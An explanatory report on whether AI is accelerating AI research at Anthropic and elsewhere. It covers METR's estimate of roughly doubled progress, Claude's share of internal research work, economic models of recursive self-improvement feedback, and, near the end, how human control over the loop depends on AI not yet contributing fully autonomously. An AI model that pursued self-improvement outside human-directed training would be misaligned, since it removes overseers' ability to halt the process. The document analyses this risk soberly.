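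The law assumes that engineers keep doing the same mix of work, but they may do more of the tasks that now take less time. According to the summary in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa of METR argues that, under standard economic assumptions, eight times as much code implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive. For example, if a researcher's output grows with the cube root of the amount of code, eight times the code doubles that output.

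Anthropic's staff gave higher estimates. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research employees, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR had found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. In May, METR (2026) criticised the sample size, wording and coarse questions of an earlier survey, which Anthropic had used in its February risk report.

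Claude's success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks, which have no clear specification, rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 percent in May. In one such task, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude traced the problem to a single debugging setting in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this would normally have taken two or three days.

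Another copy of Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, so the percentage depends on that copy's judgment. Automatic grading can be too generous. METR found that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a public benchmark's tests. Anthropic's measure is somewhat stricter, because a session counts as a success only if the user didn't have to correct Claude.

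### Experiments with a fixed goal

Anthropic gives each new model the same code, which trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

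The size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and a company's real training software has already had years of work, so these figures don't mean that Anthropic can train Claude 52 times as fast. The exercise is more useful for comparing models with each other and with people, and by that measure Claude improved greatly in under a year.

In April 2026, Anthropic also described a research project that Claude agents had carried out from start to finish. The question was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. Researchers measure success by how much of the gap between two scores a method recovers:

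$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{result} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

The gap is the difference between the weak supervisor's own score and the strong model's score when it trains on correct answers. If these scores were 60 and 80 percent, recovering 23 percent of the gap would give 64.6 percent, and recovering 97 percent would give 79.4 percent.

Two human researchers recovered 23 percent in about a week, and the agents recovered 97 percent. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with one another. They worked for a combined 800 hours, perhaps ten times as long as the two people, and used about $18,000 of computing power, or about $22.50 an hour.

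The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. A method can fit one experimental setup closely without being much use elsewhere, so the result is weak evidence that Claude found a technique Anthropic can use. It is strong evidence that Claude can search for a solution once someone has defined success, as people did here by choosing the problem and writing the scoring rules.

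### The next-step test

Much of a researcher's judgement goes into deciding what to try next. To test how well Claude does this, Anthropic found 129 moments in Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 when a researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track. It showed several Claude models only the work up to each moment and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice.

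Claude Opus 4.5 won 51 percent of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview, released about five months later, won 64 percent. With only 129 moments, each figure has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

The 64 percent comes from moments Anthropic deliberately picked because the researcher had chosen badly, so a model could often win by suggesting something ordinary. It doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers. On another 127 moments, when the researcher's next move had been strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time. The true mix of strong and bad decisions is unknown, but if nine in ten of a researcher's decisions were strong and one in ten were bad, Mythos Preview would beat the researcher about 24 percent of the time.

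### What people still decided

According to Anthropic, people at the company still decided which problems mattered, which results to trust, and when to give up on an approach. Claude could usually find a method once it had a goal.

Three months later, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies regularly publish how much of their research AI does, how well people oversee it, and how they divide their computing power. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) reports the main result, that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's model research and development. "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised.

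*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains the measurement. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was. In February, Claude led less than 1 percent of the work. By August, Claude was at least a collaborator on more than 90 percent of the work, but did none of it completely autonomously.

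This measure is broader than a count of code, but Claude both gathered the evidence and rated it. The measure also doesn't account for how much each task matters. If choosing the direction of research makes up 5 percent of the tasks but determines most of the outcome, a company could automate the other 95 percent and still depend heavily on a few people.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had developed an automated "research intern". According to Fortune, the company uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined work. Interns generally work on problems that somebody else has chosen, so the term fits both the division of labour at Anthropic and Pachocki's statement that models do not yet direct a research programme.

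OpenAI's longer-term goal is an automated AI researcher. Chan and colleagues note that Sam Altman, its chief executive, expects to have one by 2028. The main difference between an intern and a researcher is that the researcher picks the question, and Anthropic's data covers that part of the job least well.

### METR's estimate of the acceleration

METR tried to measure directly whether models are improving faster, which lines of code and job titles don't show. Its staff worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They had access to internal training metrics and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and they interviewed about 15 employees, but they did not test the unreleased models themselves.

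Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. They compared how fast its scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the results:

| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
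| Range across other analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

At 1.9 times the earlier rate, one year brings about as much progress as 23 months did before. The 95 percent interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score. Changing the assumptions, such as how difficulty is distributed across the test tasks, gives a wider range, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

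METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more plausible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models' scores alone could reflect a single jump with Claude Mythos followed by progress at the old rate. The internal models' scores don't fit that pattern, and adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

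METR's researchers guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026. AI's effect could still be large or modest, depending on how much progress sped up. If progress rose from 1 to 1.9 times the old rate, AI would have contributed 0.72 of the 0.9 increase. Under the 1.4 estimate, it would have contributed 0.32 of the 0.4 increase.

According to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), the researchers ruled out growth in the computing power used for training as the cause of the speedup. But METR thinks factors besides AI probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, and one employee said hiring was probably the biggest reason.

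Another employee said AI could have helped by letting researchers try many more experiments, some of which they used to skip because each idea took a day or two to program. In informal polls in October, staff said on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them 12 times as fast at their own work. METR gave these polls little weight. Even if the estimates were accurate, a researcher who sets up twelve experiments in the time one used to take may still have to wait for the computers to run them, and most may fail.

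### Redactions and thresholds

Readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR's researchers had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other AI developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and mark where the redactions mattered. Its staff did not all agree on the conclusions, and much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

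Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic crosses it when capabilities are improving, or it expects them to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

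Anthropic's earlier public statements were more cautious than its private ones. Brinsa reports that in a public report in August, the company said AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In a private version of the same report, it gave a central estimate of just under 2 times and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR used numbers in the private version to calculate a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

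### When feedback sustains itself

A model can speed up research without starting a self-sustaining acceleration. METR's Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed this difference in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 note on a paper that models whether the feedback could be strong enough for such an acceleration.

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) breaks the feedback into three stages. Better AI supplies more research labour. That labour adds to the total research effort, which also needs computing power for experiments. More effort then produces better AI. The strength of the whole loop depends on how strong each stage is.

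A simplified example with invented numbers shows how they combine. Suppose that AI capability rises in equal steps and that the first step takes 12 months. Each step multiplies the available research labour by $a$, and each new step needs $d$ times as much effort as the last because the easier discoveries have already been made. The company's computing power stays fixed, so multiplying labour by $a$ multiplies effort only by $a^\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. The next step then takes

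$$T_{\text{next}} = T \times \frac{d}{a^{\alpha}}$$

Progress speeds up if $a^\alpha$ is greater than $d$, and slows down if it is smaller. With $a = 4$ and $d = 1.5$, the steps take this many months:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra labour from AI | 12 | 18 | 27 | 41 | 61 |
| Computing power is a tight limit ($\alpha = 0.2$) | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 |
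| Break-even ($\alpha \approx 0.29$) | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Labour matters more ($\alpha = 0.5$) | 12 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 4 |

In the second row, the fifth step takes 20 months with AI's help instead of 61, but each step still takes longer than the one before, so the feedback fades. In the last row, each gain makes the next come sooner. That pattern can't continue forever, because infinitely many steps would then have to fit into 48 months, and every training run takes time. Some limit would have to slow the process first.

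The labour exponent $\alpha$ can change. A laboratory short of programmers benefits greatly from AI that can program, but once it has plenty of programming labour, it may be short of computing power. The laboratory could start in the last row of the table and move to the second after a few steps. New computing power would have the opposite effect, and companies are buying a lot of it.

METR's estimate of 1.9 doesn't show which row Anthropic is in, because it compares only two periods and every row except the first describes a company that AI has made faster. Progress that kept speeding up over several generations of models, after allowing for hiring and new computers, would be much better evidence of self-sustaining feedback. The rise in the share of work that Claude leads suggests that the first stage of the loop is getting stronger.

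Davidson thinks METR's findings show fairly clearly that full automation of AI research is closer than he had believed, but he regards them as only moderate evidence that research would then accelerate by itself. Some of the recent speedup may also have come because reinforcement learning made progress easier, which would strengthen the third stage without any help from AI.

### Computing power as a limit

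Some economists expect limited computing power to cancel out most of the benefit of automated researchers, because an experiment takes just as long to run no matter who designed it. Davidson replies that the strongest version of this view now looks wrong, because Anthropic roughly doubled its rate of progress, largely through extra labour, without running into that limit. He still finds it plausible that computing power will hold research back later. Some new algorithms may also be useful only in much larger training runs, so better researchers alone could not find them.

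Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's staff found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks, so outsiders have to take this conclusion largely on trust. Anthropic lists shortages of chips and electricity among the things that could stall progress, but considers a stall unlikely.

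### Whether judgement can be automated

METR's estimate covers "well-specified tasks", which a program or a model can grade. Salvaggio (2026) objects in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains models on this kind of task. Rapid progress on such tasks may be only weak evidence that models can choose a good research question.

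He cites a 2026 experiment in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, before the papers became public. The agents had to design and carry out the research, and the people who wrote the papers graded the results. The agents handled the engineering but did badly at the rest of the research. They made poor use of feedback and kept going when an approach had plainly failed.

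Anthropic replies that AI research depends less on inspired ideas than people tend to think. Important inventions, such as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart. Between them, researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is good at this. If people spent nearly all their time choosing directions while Claude did the rest, each person could direct far more work than before, even if Claude never developed good research judgement.

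The reply convincingly explains faster progress under human direction, but it doesn't show that people could stop directing the work. In the NeurIPS experiment the agents failed to recognise a dead end, and people at Anthropic still decided whether a line of work was one. The models improved on the next-step test, but the results from the 127 moments when researchers had chosen well suggest that Claude would often have made those sessions worse.

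### The company's interest in the answer

Anthropic provided much of this evidence while it was preparing to sell shares, and METR published its assessment two weeks before trading began. Salvaggio points out the timing and says METR has close ties to the industry. A company whose product speeds up its own research would probably appeal to investors.

METR took no payment for the assessment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens that METR's staff used mostly to analyse data. A high estimate would appeal to investors, but it would also bring Anthropic closer to a threshold in its own safety policy. The company's public report in August implied a lower estimate than METR thought the evidence supported. These facts make simple exaggeration less likely, but they do not make up for the missing evidence, and a reader who distrusts both organisations cannot repeat the analysis.

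### What the "self" is

Companies disagree about what counts as recursive self-improvement. According to Fortune, some use the term for any contribution AI makes to improving models, while others reserve it for AI that improves them fully autonomously. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defines it broadly, as AI's growing ability to build its next generation. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that in a broad sense it has been happening for years, since people use one generation of models to write code for the next.

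Salvaggio doubts that the "self" in the phrase refers to anything definite. Every automated loop needs a signal that stands in for human judgement, and something has to correct the signal when it goes wrong. At Anthropic, people do much of this. He also warns that many copies of one model may all settle on the same ideas because they have the same training, whereas a varied group of researchers would not.

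One answer is to treat the whole laboratory, including its staff, models, code and computers, as the thing that improves itself. This works for the question of how fast AI will advance, because the table above applies whether people or models supply the labour. But "self" then means very little, since any company that uses its own products to make better ones would qualify.

The narrower meaning matters for control. According to Chan and Huamani, METR understood in October that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training. However, Anthropic's researchers reported early "signs of life". Until AI can make such contributions, Anthropic can stop the loop by not starting the next training run.
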